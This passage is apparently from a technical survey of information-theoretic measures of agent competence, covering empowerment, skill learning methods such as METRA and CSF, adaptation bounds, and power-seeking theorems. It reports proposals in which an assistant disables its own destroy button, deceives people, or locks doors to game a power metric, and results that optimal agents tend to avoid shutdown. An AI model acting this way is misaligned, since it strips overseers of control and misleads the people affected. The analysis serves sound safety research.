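An observer may fail to identify a goal because of the agent or because of the channel. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues divide the observer's remaining uncertainty into *aliasing*, which comes from different goals producing the same behaviour, and *ambiguity*, which comes from different behaviours producing trajectories that the observer can't tell apart. If a hundred goals produce only two behaviours, goal information can't exceed 1 bit, even if the agent carries out both behaviours perfectly.

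The split distinguishes two agents that earlier had the same success rate of 0.40 and the same C of 0.15. One had learned only two of four actions, and the other used all four in a moderate wind:

| Agent | Goal information | Aliasing | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two actions, calmer air | 0.28 bits | 1.19 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Four actions, moderate wind | 0.08 bits | 0 | 1.92 bits |

The two-action agent treats goals 1, 3 and 4 alike, so training could help it. The other agent already has a separate behaviour for every goal, and the wind accounts for all of its uncertainty. Such aliasing doesn't always show a lack of skill, though, because an ideal agent uses the same action for two goals when that action is the best available way to reach both.

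### Random environments

The switchboard and the swapped interface are deliberately extreme examples. To compare the quantities in ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person had one move and could choose among eight actions. Each action had randomly drawn probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Any of the five could be the person's goal, and she always chose the action most likely to achieve it. The researchers set ζ to 1 and used no discount.

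The chain held in all 50,000 states, as it must if the proof is right. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal information 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Of the 2.32 bits of initial uncertainty about the goal, ambiguity accounted for 1.687 and aliasing for 0.138. Aliasing occurred in a third of the states, even though the person always acted optimally.

Within an environment, the measures usually ranked states similarly. Empowerment and goal information put about 88 per cent of pairs of states in the same order, and goal information and the floor did so for about 81 per cent. The top-ranked state matched less often. It was the same for empowerment and goal information in 57.8 per cent of environments, and for goal information and the floor in 41.8 per cent.

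This agreement is stronger than the coin flip to which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it, since two random picks from 50 states would match only 2 per cent of the time. Disagreements also tended to be small. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal information.

However, the design excluded both failures in the earlier examples. Every outcome was a possible goal, so the person had no useless influence, and no interface had swapped connections. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that adding either failure could eliminate the agreement. Even without them, agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

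### An assistant that protects a person's power

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues set out to prove how the measures relate, and a companion paper covers how an assistant would act if it maximised each one. But their examples show problems with two of these objectives. Some researchers have proposed that an AI assistant that doesn't know what a person wants should maximise her empowerment, but in the locked-doors example, doing so can leave her unable to reach any of her goals. An assistant that maximises goal information can't tell a working interface from one with swapped connections. Only high attainment guarantees that the other quantities are above some minimum.

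Heitzig and Potham propose an assistant that favours actions leading to more long-term human power, without fully maximising it. They predict that it would differ in several ways from an assistant that maximises empowerment. For example, it would offer fewer options to a person who makes mistakes, whereas the empowerment maximiser would offer as many as possible. Suppose she is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other option. With the exponent ζ set to 2, the best menu by their formula has about 19 options. She would then get what she wanted only about 53 per cent of the time, so a designer who cares more about mistakes would need a higher exponent.

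They also analyse whether the assistant would let people switch it off. In their simplified model, it usually leaves a pause button working but disables a button that would destroy it, because the person would permanently lose its help. They expect it might also give people false beliefs about one another when this makes more goals attainable. They are unsure whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it raises total power as they measure it. But a person whom the assistant deceives or prevents from shutting it down loses a kind of control, and the total can hide that loss.

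Raising one person's power can also harm others. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Yang and colleagues, in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of generated environments. Heitzig and Potham address this by giving extra weight to the people with the least power.

Attainment also depends on the assistant's model of the person and the world. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on the approach, warns that training might produce a convenient but inaccurate model, and calls for independent attempts to find faults. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective by itself.

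They add that an assistant maximising attainment could game the choice of goals. Heitzig and Potham require only that every state belong to at least one possible goal. In the hall with the switches, five goals are enough, one for each room and one for staying in the hall. If the doors work, the person can achieve all five, which gives her 2.3 bits of power without discounting. If they are locked, she can only stay in the hall, which gives her zero bits.

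But the condition also allows a separate goal for every state, including every arrangement of the switches. With the doors locked, she can reach 64 arrangements in three steps, which gives her 6 bits. With the doors working, she still has only 2.3 bits, so an assistant using this list of goals would lock them.

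## Does learning varied skills make an agent better at reaching goals?

*Mutual information skill learning*, or MISL, trains an agent before it has a goal or a reward, using a quantity closely related to goal information. The trainer supplies arbitrary skill labels instead of goals, and the agent learns to behave so differently under each label that an observer could tell which one it had. Researchers hope that an agent with many distinct skills will need little further training once it has a goal.

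It isn't obvious why this works. The agent earns reward for being easy to read, not for reaching any particular state. The interface with swapped connections was also easy to read, but it never delivered the right outcome. Modirshanechi and colleagues call the success of these methods a theoretical mystery, and offer an explanation that depends on how the trainer measures variety and how the tester scores goals.

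### Training without a reward from outside

At the start of each run, the trainer draws a label at random, with every label equally likely. The agent then acts, using the label as an input to its policy. A *classifier*, usually a neural network, receives a record of what happened, such as the agent's final state, and estimates the probability of each label. The trainer adjusts the classifier to give the true label a higher probability, and rewards the agent with the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave that label.

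The agent and the classifier reinforce each other's learning. If an agent on the four platforms happens to land on platform 2 slightly more often under label 3 than under the other labels, the classifier starts to associate platform 2 with label 3. Landing there under label 3 then brings more reward, so the agent does it more often, and the pattern becomes easier to detect.

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra introduced a version of this method in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), where the classifier used the first and last states of a run. In *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018), by Eysenbach and colleagues, the classifier could use any single state the agent visited. A later method, DADS, reverses the prediction by training a model to predict the next state from the current state and the label. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) shows that each of the three maximises a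 lower bound on a different version of mutual information.

The bound is necessary because the exact quantity is hard to compute. For a label Z and an outcome S′, the mutual information is H(Z) − H(Z | S′). The first term is known, since the trainer chose how to draw the labels. The second depends on p(z | s′), the true probability of each label after a given outcome, and calculating it would mean adding up every path by which the agent could have got there. The classifier's estimate, q(z | s′), takes its place:

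I(Z; S′) ≥ H(Z) + the average of log₂ q(z | s′)

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, derives the same kind of bound for single actions. Multiplying and dividing p by q inside the logarithm splits H(Z | S′) into the average of −log₂ q, which the trainer can estimate from runs, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and q. The divergence is never negative, so leaving it out can only raise the estimate of H(Z | S′) and lower the estimate of the mutual information, from which H(Z | S′) is subtracted. The average of log₂ q is the agent's average reward, so an agent that earns more reward raises the bound.

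A low bound can come from a poor classifier even when the skills are distinct. In the platform example, suppose the agent has one skill for each platform, and its jumps land as intended 70 per cent of the time, with the misses spread evenly over the other platforms. A fully trained classifier gives the most likely label a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1. The average of log₂ q is 0.7 × log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.1 = −1.36, so the bound is 2 − 1.36 = 0.64 bits, which is the exact mutual information. For the same behaviour, a half-trained classifier that gives 0.4 and 0.2 produces a bound of only 0.38 bits, and an overconfident one that gives 0.97 and 0.01 produces a bound slightly below zero.

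### Why overlapping skills stall

At the start of training, most skills visit the same few states near the starting point. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) identifies this overlap as the main reason the standard method learns only small sets of skills. If four skills behave identically, the best classifier gives every label a probability of 0.25, and the agent's reward is log₂ 0.25 = −2 wherever it lands. Since every behaviour gets the same reward, the policy hardly changes, so the classifier hardly changes either.

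The proposed remedy builds on a result from Choi and colleagues (2021). The bound holds for any q, including one that never learns. Suppose each label is itself a place, and q is a fixed bell curve centred on the agent's final position, with a width σ that the designer chooses. The agent's reward, using natural logarithms, is then

log q = a constant − (distance from the final position to the labelled place)² / 2σ²

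This is an ordinary reward for getting close to a goal, so goal-conditioned learning is a special case of maximising a bound on mutual information, and therefore on empowerment.

Unlike the trained classifier, the fixed one gives the agent a direction from the beginning. Suppose σ is 1 metre and the goal is 5 metres away. The penalty is 16/2 = 8 nats for stopping 4 metres short and 4.5 nats for stopping 3 metres short. Moving a metre closer therefore reduces the penalty even if every other skill still stops in the same place.

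The designer has to choose the range of goals. Suppose the agent can go up to 10 metres either way along a corridor and always gets as close to its goal as it can. If the designer draws goals evenly from within 5 metres of the start, the bound is 2.0 bits. With a range of 10 metres, it is 3.0 bits. With a range of 20 metres, half the goals are out of reach and the bound drops to −8.0 bits. The agent's abilities are the same in all three cases, but only the 10-metre range gives a good idea of them.

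*Hierarchical Empowerment* has the agent learn the range too. The agent practises goals in and just outside the current range, then the trainer adjusts the range to fit what the agent can now reach, and the two steps repeat. The entropy term H(Z) rewards a larger range, while the distance penalty discourages one that includes unreachable goals. In the corridor, the two terms balance when the range is a little over 11 metres.

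Long journeys also require stacking several such agents in levels. Each level chooses goals for the level below, and only the lowest level moves the body. If every level divides its task into ten parts, four levels can cover 10,000 basic actions without any level planning more than ten decisions at a time. In a simulated navigation task with a four-legged robot, agents with four levels learned skills covering an area more than a hundred times larger than in earlier work, and agents with more levels did better than those with fewer.

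These results depend on two strong assumptions. The agent must have a model of how its environment responds to actions, and its goals must be spread evenly over a simple region such as a box. The second assumption fits an open floor better than a maze. Choi and colleagues' result also explains only the case where labels are goals. In most skill learning, a label is a number or a direction, and somebody has to decide afterwards which skill to use for each goal.

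### From skills to goals

Modirshanechi and colleagues represent the agent's choice of skill by a map f, so that when the tester names goal g, the agent runs skill f(g). The goal then affects behaviour only through the skill. Goal information therefore equals the information that the skill label carries about the outcome, provided we weight each skill by how often the agent uses it across the tested goals. The quantity measured in training is nearly the same, but it weights every skill equally, which makes it a measure of effective empowerment. The two quantities differ only because some skills may serve more goals than others.

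Proposition 6.1 limits the difference:

|skill information in training − goal information| ≤ h(δ) + δ log₂[M²(M − 1)]

Here h(δ) is again the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ, and M is the number of possible outcomes, which must be at least the number of skills. The quantity δ measures how unevenly the goals use the skills. To calculate it, we add up how far each skill's share of the goals is from an equal share, then halve the total. If every skill serves the same number of goals, δ is zero and the two figures are identical.

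Suppose an agent has learned three perfectly reliable skills, which take it to platforms 1, 2 and 3, and a tester may name any of four platforms. The agent has no good skill for platform 4, so f assigns it the skill for platform 1. In training, the skill information is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. In the test, the first skill is used for half the goals and the others for a quarter each, so the goal information is 1.50 bits. The actual loss is less than 0.1 bits, but with δ = 1/6, the proposition's bound on the loss is 1.58 bits, which is nearly all the skill information.

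This weakens the guarantee about success. Theorem 6.1, which links goal information to goal sensitivity, guarantees that a consistent policy with 1.50 bits of goal information on four platforms succeeds at least 75 per cent of the time. This agent succeeds exactly that often. But its training score and δ alone guarantee a success rate barely above chance, which is 25 per cent.

With four platforms, the smallest nonzero value of δ is 1/6, so the guarantee is either exact or close to worthless. Larger environments allow smaller imbalances. With 100 states, the possible loss is 0.28 bits out of a maximum of 6.64 when δ is 0.01, and 5.79 bits when δ is 0.25.

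Uneven use doesn't necessarily reduce success. The agent with three skills fails at platform 4 whichever skill it uses, so its success rate would still be 75 per cent with a different map. But uneven use makes a good training score a less reliable sign of good performance. The score can be badly misleading if an agent learns 50 skills and the goals people care about call for only two, because the other 48 raise the score and do little else. Modirshanechi and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers check δ at test time, and warn against assuming that a larger set of skills is better.

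The guarantee also requires a consistent policy, and a suitable map can always provide one. But the best skill for a goal may depend on where the agent starts, in which case researchers have to calculate δ separately for each starting state.

### Different paths to the same place

Skills can vary in their final states, the states along the way or their whole trajectories. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that each of the three criteria for reaching a goal has its own matching measure of variety. The middle column below shows what the classifier should receive, and the last column names a method that comes close. The matches for the two older methods are based on Zheng and colleagues' description of them.

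| Criterion | Matching record of behaviour | Closest existing method |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent goal | State when the run stops at a random moment | *Diversity Is All You Need* |
| Exact timing | State at step K | *Variational Intrinsic Control* |
| Opportunity window | List of first arrivals, discounted for delay | None; some methods use the whole trajectory |

To show how a mismatch can matter, they describe skills that follow different paths but end in the same state. For example, suppose an agent in A on the dry four-cell floor has two skills, each two steps long, and the classifier receives the whole path. One skill goes to D through B, and the other through C. The classifier can always tell them apart, so the skill information is 1 bit, the most that two labels can carry.

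Now suppose the tester uses exact timing with K = 2. The agent ends up in D whichever skill it runs, so its goal sensitivity is zero and its success rate is 25 per cent, whatever map is chosen. A second agent might have one skill that ends in A and another that ends in D, which gives it a goal sensitivity of 0.25. It also earns 1 bit in training, so the training objective does not favour its skills over the first agent's.

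An agent may still learn useful skills by luck. Four two-step paths start at A, which gives six possible pairs, and in only two of those pairs do both paths end in the same cell. With four labels instead of two, the agent would have to use all four paths to get the highest score, so it would reach both A and D. But the number of paths grows quickly with the length of a run, and in a long run an agent can assign all its labels to detours.

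The two skills that end in D are useful if the tester allows two steps and doesn't discount later arrivals. The agent can then reach B, C and D in time. Its success rate is 75 per cent and its goal sensitivity is 0.25.

The theory is less useful for opportunity windows, however. Information about the whole trajectory is only a loose upper limit on information about first arrivals, and without further assumptions the theorem doesn't guarantee success based on either quantity. Modirshanechi and colleagues leave open which measure of variety is best in this case and advise caution in choosing one.

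### What the experiments compared

Modirshanechi and colleagues ran no experiments, so they didn't test whether matching the training objective to the criterion improves results in practice. The experiments by Zheng and colleagues come closer to testing whether skills help an agent reach goals. Eysenbach co-wrote both papers and *Diversity Is All You Need*.

Mutual information can be as high for skills that barely move the agent as for skills that take it far. For example, four skills that each move the agent one step in a different direction are as easy to tell apart as four that take it to the far corners of a field, so both sets score 2 bits. Park, Rybkin and Levine raised this problem in 2024 and proposed METRA, a method based on a different measure of dependence. METRA learns a map φ that places every state at a point in an abstract space, and limits how far apart φ may place consecutive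 states. Each skill's label z is a direction in that space. The agent's reward for moving from s to s′ is its progress in that direction, (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, so the agent gets more reward for going further.

Zheng and colleagues argue that METRA is still a form of mutual information skill learning. They prove that the way it learns φ approximately maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the label and a move from one state to the next. The agent's reward leaves out the part of the bound that penalises large movements in the abstract space, and this omission encourages exploration.

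A simpler method, *contrastive successor features* (CSF), builds on this analysis. It learns φ by maximising the information bound directly, then rewards the agent in the same way as METRA. The agent needs no further training to reach a goal, because the tester can give it the skill label that points from the current state to the goal. If φ places the agent at (0, 0) and the goal at (3, 4), for instance, the label is (0.6, 0.8).

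The researchers compared CSF with METRA and four older methods, including *Diversity Is All You Need* and DADS. They used six simulated tasks, four with walking or running bodies and two with robot arms. In four of the tasks, the agent received only small camera images. They trained each method with ten random seeds and scored goal-reaching as the fraction of time steps the agent spent at the goal.

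On a two-legged running task called HalfCheetah, all the methods reached goals about equally well. On the harder Humanoid task, METRA and CSF did best, with METRA slightly ahead. Across all the tasks, METRA and CSF were roughly level, each doing better on some. They also did best when the researchers trained a second policy to choose skills for two further tasks, reaching a target with the Humanoid and jumping hurdles with the HalfCheetah.

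So skills learned without any reward can be useful for reaching goals later. But further tests on a four-legged robot suggest that more information doesn't always mean better skills. When the researchers put the missing part of the bound back into CSF's reward, so that the agent maximised mutual information alone, the agent failed to discover useful skills. Other ways of scoring the match between movements and labels also did very badly, although they too estimate mutual information. These tests measured how much ground the robot covered, not how often it reached a goal.

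The comparison of methods doesn't test the matching prediction either. It used the same criterion for every method. This criterion rewards the agent for each step it spends at the goal, so it is close to a persistent goal. According to the table above, the objective of *Diversity Is All You Need* suits this criterion, yet CSF and METRA did better on Humanoid. A suitable objective is evidently not enough if the agent can't optimise it well. The theory's guarantees also don't apply directly to these robots, because the guarantees assume a finite number of states and skills, while a robot's position and a label's direction vary continuously.

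A direct test would train otherwise identical agents on each measure of variety and score every agent under all three criteria. The environment would need some randomness, because without it the shortest path is best for both a persistent goal and an opportunity window. It should also offer many routes to the same endpoint, so that an agent trained to vary its trajectory can learn useless detours.

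## Does control over future states bring high reward on other tasks?

Reaching a named state is only one kind of task. A courier, for example, may earn something at every address, more at some than others, and nothing on the road between them. A *reward function* describes such a task by giving each state s a number, r(s). Whether control helps depends on how the rewards differ between the states the agent can choose from.

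If p(s) is the probability that the discounted future state is s, then

return = Σ p(s) r(s)

once we scale the return by 1 − γ, as for a persistent goal. A named goal is the special case with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. The formula is linear in p, so when an agent changes its behaviour and the distribution shifts from p to p′, its return changes by

Σ [p′(s) − p(s)] r(s)

Control therefore raises the return only if it lets the agent shift probability from states with low rewards to states with high ones.

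On the four platforms, 70 per cent of jumps land as intended. Suppose platform 1 gives a reward of 3, platform 2 gives 1 and the others give nothing. An agent that aims at platform 1 gets 0.7 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.2 on average, while an agent that picks its target at random gets 1, the mean of the four rewards. For any set of rewards, aiming at the platform with the highest reward gains 0.6 × (highest reward − mean reward) over picking at random, which is 1.2 here. If every platform gives a reward of 3, the gain is zero, although the agent has as much control as before. If one platform gives a reward of 1 and the rest give nothing, the gain is 0.45, which is the agent's goal sensitivity.

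### Preparing for an unknown task

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew even if you have no bottle to open. They expect most people to say yes because owning one makes you better prepared, and they use empowerment to measure preparedness. In their "AI Empowerment Hypothesis", they conjecture that an agent that seeks empowerment without reference to any task will behave in ways that help with a range of goals.

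In support, they point to problems that empowerment-seeking agents had solved without a task reward, such as balancing a pole. They don't regard this evidence as conclusive, and they note that an agent that maximises empowerment won't go to the state a user wants if that state has low empowerment. The hiker who climbs to the peak and stays there gets only the reward at the peak. The conjecture is therefore more plausible as advice on where to wait for a task than on how to carry one out.

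An agent may have to give up some empowerment to do a task. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, calculate how much. They find the highest mutual information among the ways of choosing action sequences that give at least a required expected return. Suppose an agent has four routes, each leading with certainty to a different state, and one gives a reward of 1 while the others give nothing. If the required return is 0.25 or less, the agent can use all four routes equally often and keep the full 2 bits. If it is 0.7, the agent does best by taking the rewarded route 70 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent, which leaves 1.36 bits. If it is 1, the agent must always take the rewarded route, which leaves 0 bits. Catenacci Volpi and Polani accept that staying empowered usually reduces reward, but argue that it is worthwhile when goals change often and unexpectedly.

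In *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya trained simulated robots to maximize a weighted sum of reward and empowerment. Their agents did better than standard methods early in training and about as well at the end. This fits their expectation that empowerment helps most while the agent's policy is still poor. But the agents received the task's reward throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that control prepares an agent for a task it hasn't seen.

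### A guarantee for random rewards

*The Geometry of Empowerment* proves part of the conjecture. The agent learns a set of skills from some starting state. A tester then draws a reward function at random, and the agent, without further training, runs the skill with the highest expected return. *Adaptation*, written J, is the average of this return over all the reward functions the tester might draw.

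In the simplest version, each state's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance N, where N is the number of states. Because the mean is zero, good and bad draws cancel out for an agent with only one skill and its adaptation is zero, so J measures what an agent gains from having a choice.

Setting the reward variance to N, the number of states, makes the result independent of how finely we describe the environment. If we split every state in two, divided its probability equally between the halves, and left the variance unchanged, the halves' rewards would partly average out. Returns would then vary less even though the agent had not changed. Doubling the variance along with the number of states prevents this.

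Theorem 4.3 then guarantees that

J ≥ I(Z; S′) / (c√(2π))

where I(Z; S′) is the information in nats that the skill label Z carries about the future state S′. The constant c is the largest value of ln(1 + x)/√x, about 0.80. Adaptation is therefore at least half the information in nats, or about 0.34 for every bit. The guarantee holds for any set of skills, including the set that achieves potential empowerment.

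We can follow the proof with an example in which skill 1 always leads to one state and skill 2 always leads to another, so each reward has a variance of 2. The best skill does at least as well as the better of two options, which are running skill 1 and picking a skill at random. Both options have an average return of zero, so the better one averages half the size of the gap between their returns. That gap is (r(1) − r(2))/2, which has a variance of 1 and an average size of 0.80. Adaptation is therefore at least 0.40.

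The rest of the proof relates the gap to information, I. If an observer can tell the skills apart by the states they lead to, the skills' state distributions must differ from the average distribution. Under random rewards, that difference produces a gap in returns. The standard deviation of the gap, averaged suitably over skills, is at least I/c. With I = 0.69 nats, the final guarantee is 0.34. The actual adaptation is 0.80, the average of the better of the two rewards.

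The researchers tested the bound in two families of small environments. In one, four actions led towards four different final states, and the bound became tighter as the actions became more reliable. In the other, every action was certain to reach its own final state, and the bound became looser as the number of actions grew. The same pattern appears if we apply the formula to the platforms and count only where the agent lands:

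| Actions | Adaptation | Guaranteed minimum | Minimum as a share of adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, 70 per cent reliable | 1.24 | 0.22 | 18% |
| Four, certain | 2.06 | 0.69 | 33% |
| Two, certain | 0.80 | 0.34 | 43% |
| Ten, certain | 4.87 | 1.14 | 23% |

The definition of adaptation assumes that the agent immediately knows which skill suits the new reward. An agent that had to try a thousand skills one by one could have high adaptation under this definition and still take a long time to find the right one.

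### More empowerment, worse adaptation

A guaranteed minimum doesn't determine which of two states is better. *The Geometry of Empowerment* shows this with two starting states. The first has two actions, which lead with certainty to two different outcomes. The second has three actions, each with a different most likely outcome, which it reaches with probability 23/30, or about 77 per cent. It reaches each of the other two outcomes with probability 7/60. The first state has 1 bit of empowerment and an adaptation of 0.80, while the second has only 0.57 bits but an adaptation of 0.95.

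However, these figures use a reward variance of 2 for the two-outcome place and 3 for the three-outcome place, because the numbers of outcomes differ. If both places belong to one environment, their rewards should have the same variance. With a variance of 3, the two-outcome place has an adaptation of 0.98, slightly above the other's 0.95, and the reversal disappears. The reversal returns if the three actions work more than seven times in nine. At 80 per cent reliability, the three-outcome place has an adaptation of 1.03 and only 0.66 bits of empowerment.

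The conclusion therefore holds, though not with the original numbers. It also holds for the earlier comparison of two routes that always work with four that work 70 per cent of the time. In an environment of four platforms, the two reliable routes have more empowerment (1 bit versus 0.64) but lower adaptation (1.13 versus 1.24).

C* ranks the places in that last comparison correctly. It differs from adaptation only in which tasks it averages over. If the tester draws only reward functions that give 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest, the best achievable adaptation equals the best average success at named goals, which is C* + 1/N.

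That difference can still change a ranking. With the original 23/30 and equal reward variances, C* is 1.3/N for the three-outcome place and 1/N for the other, although the two-outcome place has slightly higher adaptation. Both results depend on how far the best available reward exceeds the average one. Going from two outcomes to three doubles this advantage for a named goal, but raises it by only half when rewards are normally distributed. Because the three actions are unreliable, the agent keeps 65 per cent of the advantage, so the three-outcome place is 30 per cent better for named goals and 2.5 per cent worse for normally distributed rewards. A high C* is therefore good evidence about named goals, but it doesn't show which state is better for every other mixture of tasks.

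### Many skills within a millimetre

In continuous environments, even the guaranteed minimum can disappear. Suppose a robot arm has 1,024 skills, each of which moves its tip to a different point within a millimetre of the same spot and keeps it there. With γ = 0.9, the skill label carries 9 bits about the discounted future state. If the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, the returns of any two skills differ by at most 0.0018. With four skills that move the tip to places a metre apart, the label carries only 1.8 bits, but the returns can differ by 0.9.

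*The Geometry of Empowerment* proves that this mismatch can be arbitrarily large. In a continuous environment, even a very small region can contain any number of distinguishable skills, and a continuum of skills gives infinite empowerment. If the reward is smooth, meaning that nearby states have similar rewards, the skills' returns still differ as little as before.

This doesn't contradict Theorem 4.3, because the theorem assumes that each state's reward is drawn independently. Two points very close together could then have completely different rewards, so an agent would benefit from being able to choose between them. Few real tasks have rewards like that. METRA responds to the same weakness in practice by rewarding skills for moving the agent further in an abstract space.

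### Rewards that the agent can't influence

Theorem 4.3 also assumes that the random rewards don't favour any state or combination of states. Suppose instead that all the platforms carry the same reward, and only its size varies between tasks. Even if the agent can reach every platform with certainty, its choice of platform doesn't affect its return, so its adaptation is zero.

The paper's general result applies to reward functions that vary more in some directions than in others, where a direction is a weighted combination of states. The guaranteed minimum is proportional to the standard deviation of the reward in the direction where it varies least. If that standard deviation is zero, so is the guaranteed minimum, and the platforms with equal rewards show that adaptation can also be zero, however many bits the agent controls.

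Equal rewards are an extreme case, but the person in the hall with seven switches had a similar problem. When the doors were locked and the switches worked, she had more empowerment than when the doors worked, but she could not improve her return on any task that concerned the rooms.

A designer who knows which features matter can measure control over those features alone. Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest this for cases where a goal specifies only part of the state, such as a robot's location but not its velocity. Skill learning would then maximise the information that skills carry about location. This makes the measure more useful but gives up the original aim of empowerment, which was to work without any knowledge of the task.

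### Tasks that the learned skills miss

Theorem 4.3 concerns average performance, so it allows a set of skills to do badly on particular tasks. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) prove in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that maximising mutual information does not produce an optimal skill for every reward function.

Suppose an agent has four actions and can land on one of three platforms. Each of the first three actions reaches a different platform 90 per cent of the time and each of the other two 5 per cent of the time. The fourth lands on platform 1 or 2 with equal probability and never on platform 3. The most informative set of skills uses only the first three actions, because the fourth is too close to the average distribution. If platform 3 carries a reward of −10 and the others zero, the best of the learned skills has an expected return of −0.5,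 while the fourth action, which the skills leave out, would have given zero.

The same paper also gives a reason to start from these skills. Suppose that after the agent has learned its skills, an adversary picks the reward function that maximises the agent's regret. The average distribution of states that the skills produce is the starting point that minimises this worst-case regret. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the agent adapts by adjusting its distribution of future states directly, with a penalty for moving far from where it began. The best starting point is then the centre of the region of reachable distributions. In Theorem 4.3, by contrast, the agent can only pick one of the skills it already has.

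### Power as the average best return

Another way to measure preparedness is to average over tasks instead of measuring information. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines a state's power, roughly, as the average return an optimal agent could get from it across many reward functions. Unlike adaptation in Theorem 4.3, this lets the agent use the best policy for each task, even if it hasn't learned that policy in advance.

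Suppose one door leads to a single final state and another leads to a room from which the agent can choose any of three. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the single state's reward averages 0.5 and the best of the three averages 0.75, so the agent has more power in the room.

Some researchers expected intelligent agents to seek power whatever their objectives, while others objected that artificial agents need not have humanlike instincts for power. Turner and colleagues wanted to settle this dispute. They proved, without assuming such instincts, that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make keeping options open optimal for most reward functions. Many environments in which somebody can shut the agent down have these symmetries.

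The proof works by shuffling rewards among states. In one of Turner and colleagues' small examples, one route ends in a state that the agent can never leave, and the other routes lead to three more states where it can stay. If the agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited time, only the state where it settles matters. Four different reward values can be assigned to these four states in 24 orders, and one of the three states on the other routes gets the highest value in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding the isolated state is best for at least half of the orders, and *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this bound to three-quarters. The share grows when there are many more states to choose from. The later paper suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die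 immediately.

The count gives every order equal weight, but designers don't choose rewards at random. Someone who wants a machine to switch itself off when it has finished will give the switched-off state a high reward, and the other 18 orders are then irrelevant. Theorem 4.3 has the same limitation, because its random rewards also favour no particular state. "Most reward functions" counts mathematical possibilities, so we would need separate evidence about the rewards that people choose or that training produces.

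More possible futures make a state valuable only if the agent also has some control over which one happens. Suppose the room with three exits sends the agent through one of them at random. With reward values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the room is then the better choice in only half of the 24 orders, the same as if it led to a single state.

Finally, the original theorems are about optimal policies, and trained agents are rarely optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses optimal policies as a model of highly intelligent agents, then extends the theory to learned policies. But an agent that seeks power in this sense doesn't maximise empowerment for its own sake, as the hiker who never leaves the peak does. It keeps its options open for as long as they may lead to more reward, then gives them up to collect it.

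### Which objectives can a reward express?

All these results start from a reward function, but some objectives don't correspond to any. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and presses a left or right button in each, and its task is to press the same side both times. No Markov reward makes both left-left and right-right better than the two mixed choices, because the left button in the second room would need more reward than the right one for left-left to beat left-right, and less for right-right to beat right-left.

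Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that there are tasks no Markov reward can express, whether the task is specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or in some other ways. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues showed that a Markov reward can express preferences only if they satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility and a further condition on how they respond to delay. Adding memory to the state can help. In the button example, a reward can express the task if the state in the second room includes which button the agent pressed in the first.

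Reward can express goal sensitivity, even though goal sensitivity compares behaviour under different goals, because each run contributes to C separately. A run's contribution is the agent's success at the goal it pursued, minus its average success at all N goals in the same run. With a persistent goal, this is the return for a reward of 1 − 1/N whenever the agent is at its goal and −1/N otherwise.

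This reward is Markov as long as the state includes the agent's goal. Without the goal in the state, no reward function would work, because there would always be an optimal policy that ignores the goal, and such a policy has a C of zero. The state must also include the number of steps taken, so that the agent earns reward only at step K.

An opportunity window requires more memory, because the state has to record which places the agent has already visited. The agent then receives the usual reward for reaching its goal, but loses 1/N of the reward for arriving at each place it reaches for the first time, including the goal. In the earlier four-state example, an agent that reached g₂ through g₁ got 1 − 2/4 = 0.5 by this count, while the less reliable direct route got 0.9 − 1/4 = 0.65. The deduction for visiting g₁ explains why maximising C led the agent to avoid it.

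Goal information, however, is not the return of any fixed reward, even if the state includes the goal. The agent that aims correctly on the four platforms and the earlier one that mixed up every goal each have 0.64 bits of goal information. If a third agent tosses a coin to decide which of the two to imitate, its return for any fixed reward must be halfway between theirs. If goal information were such a return, the third agent would therefore also have 0.64 bits. It has only 0.28 bits, because an observer can't tell which agent it is imitating. The third agent's goal sensitivity is exactly halfway between the other two, as a return would be. C is 0.45 for the first agent, −0.15 for the second and 0.15 for the third.

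Skill learning therefore has to keep changing the agent's reward as the classifier learns to recognise the agent's behaviour. Leibfried and colleagues faced a similar difficulty when they added empowerment to reward. One term in the sum depended on the policy they were trying to find, so they had to prove that the problem still had a unique solution for the best achievable values. They also proposed a simpler version, which calculates each state's empowerment in advance and adds it to the task's reward as a fixed bonus. That version is an ordinary reward function, but it rewards the agent for being in states that offer control, whether or not the agent uses that control.

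## What has to be chosen before competence can be measured?

With the four platforms, the goals were obvious because the agent had four places to land. In most environments the tester has to choose the goals, and C depends on which ones they choose.

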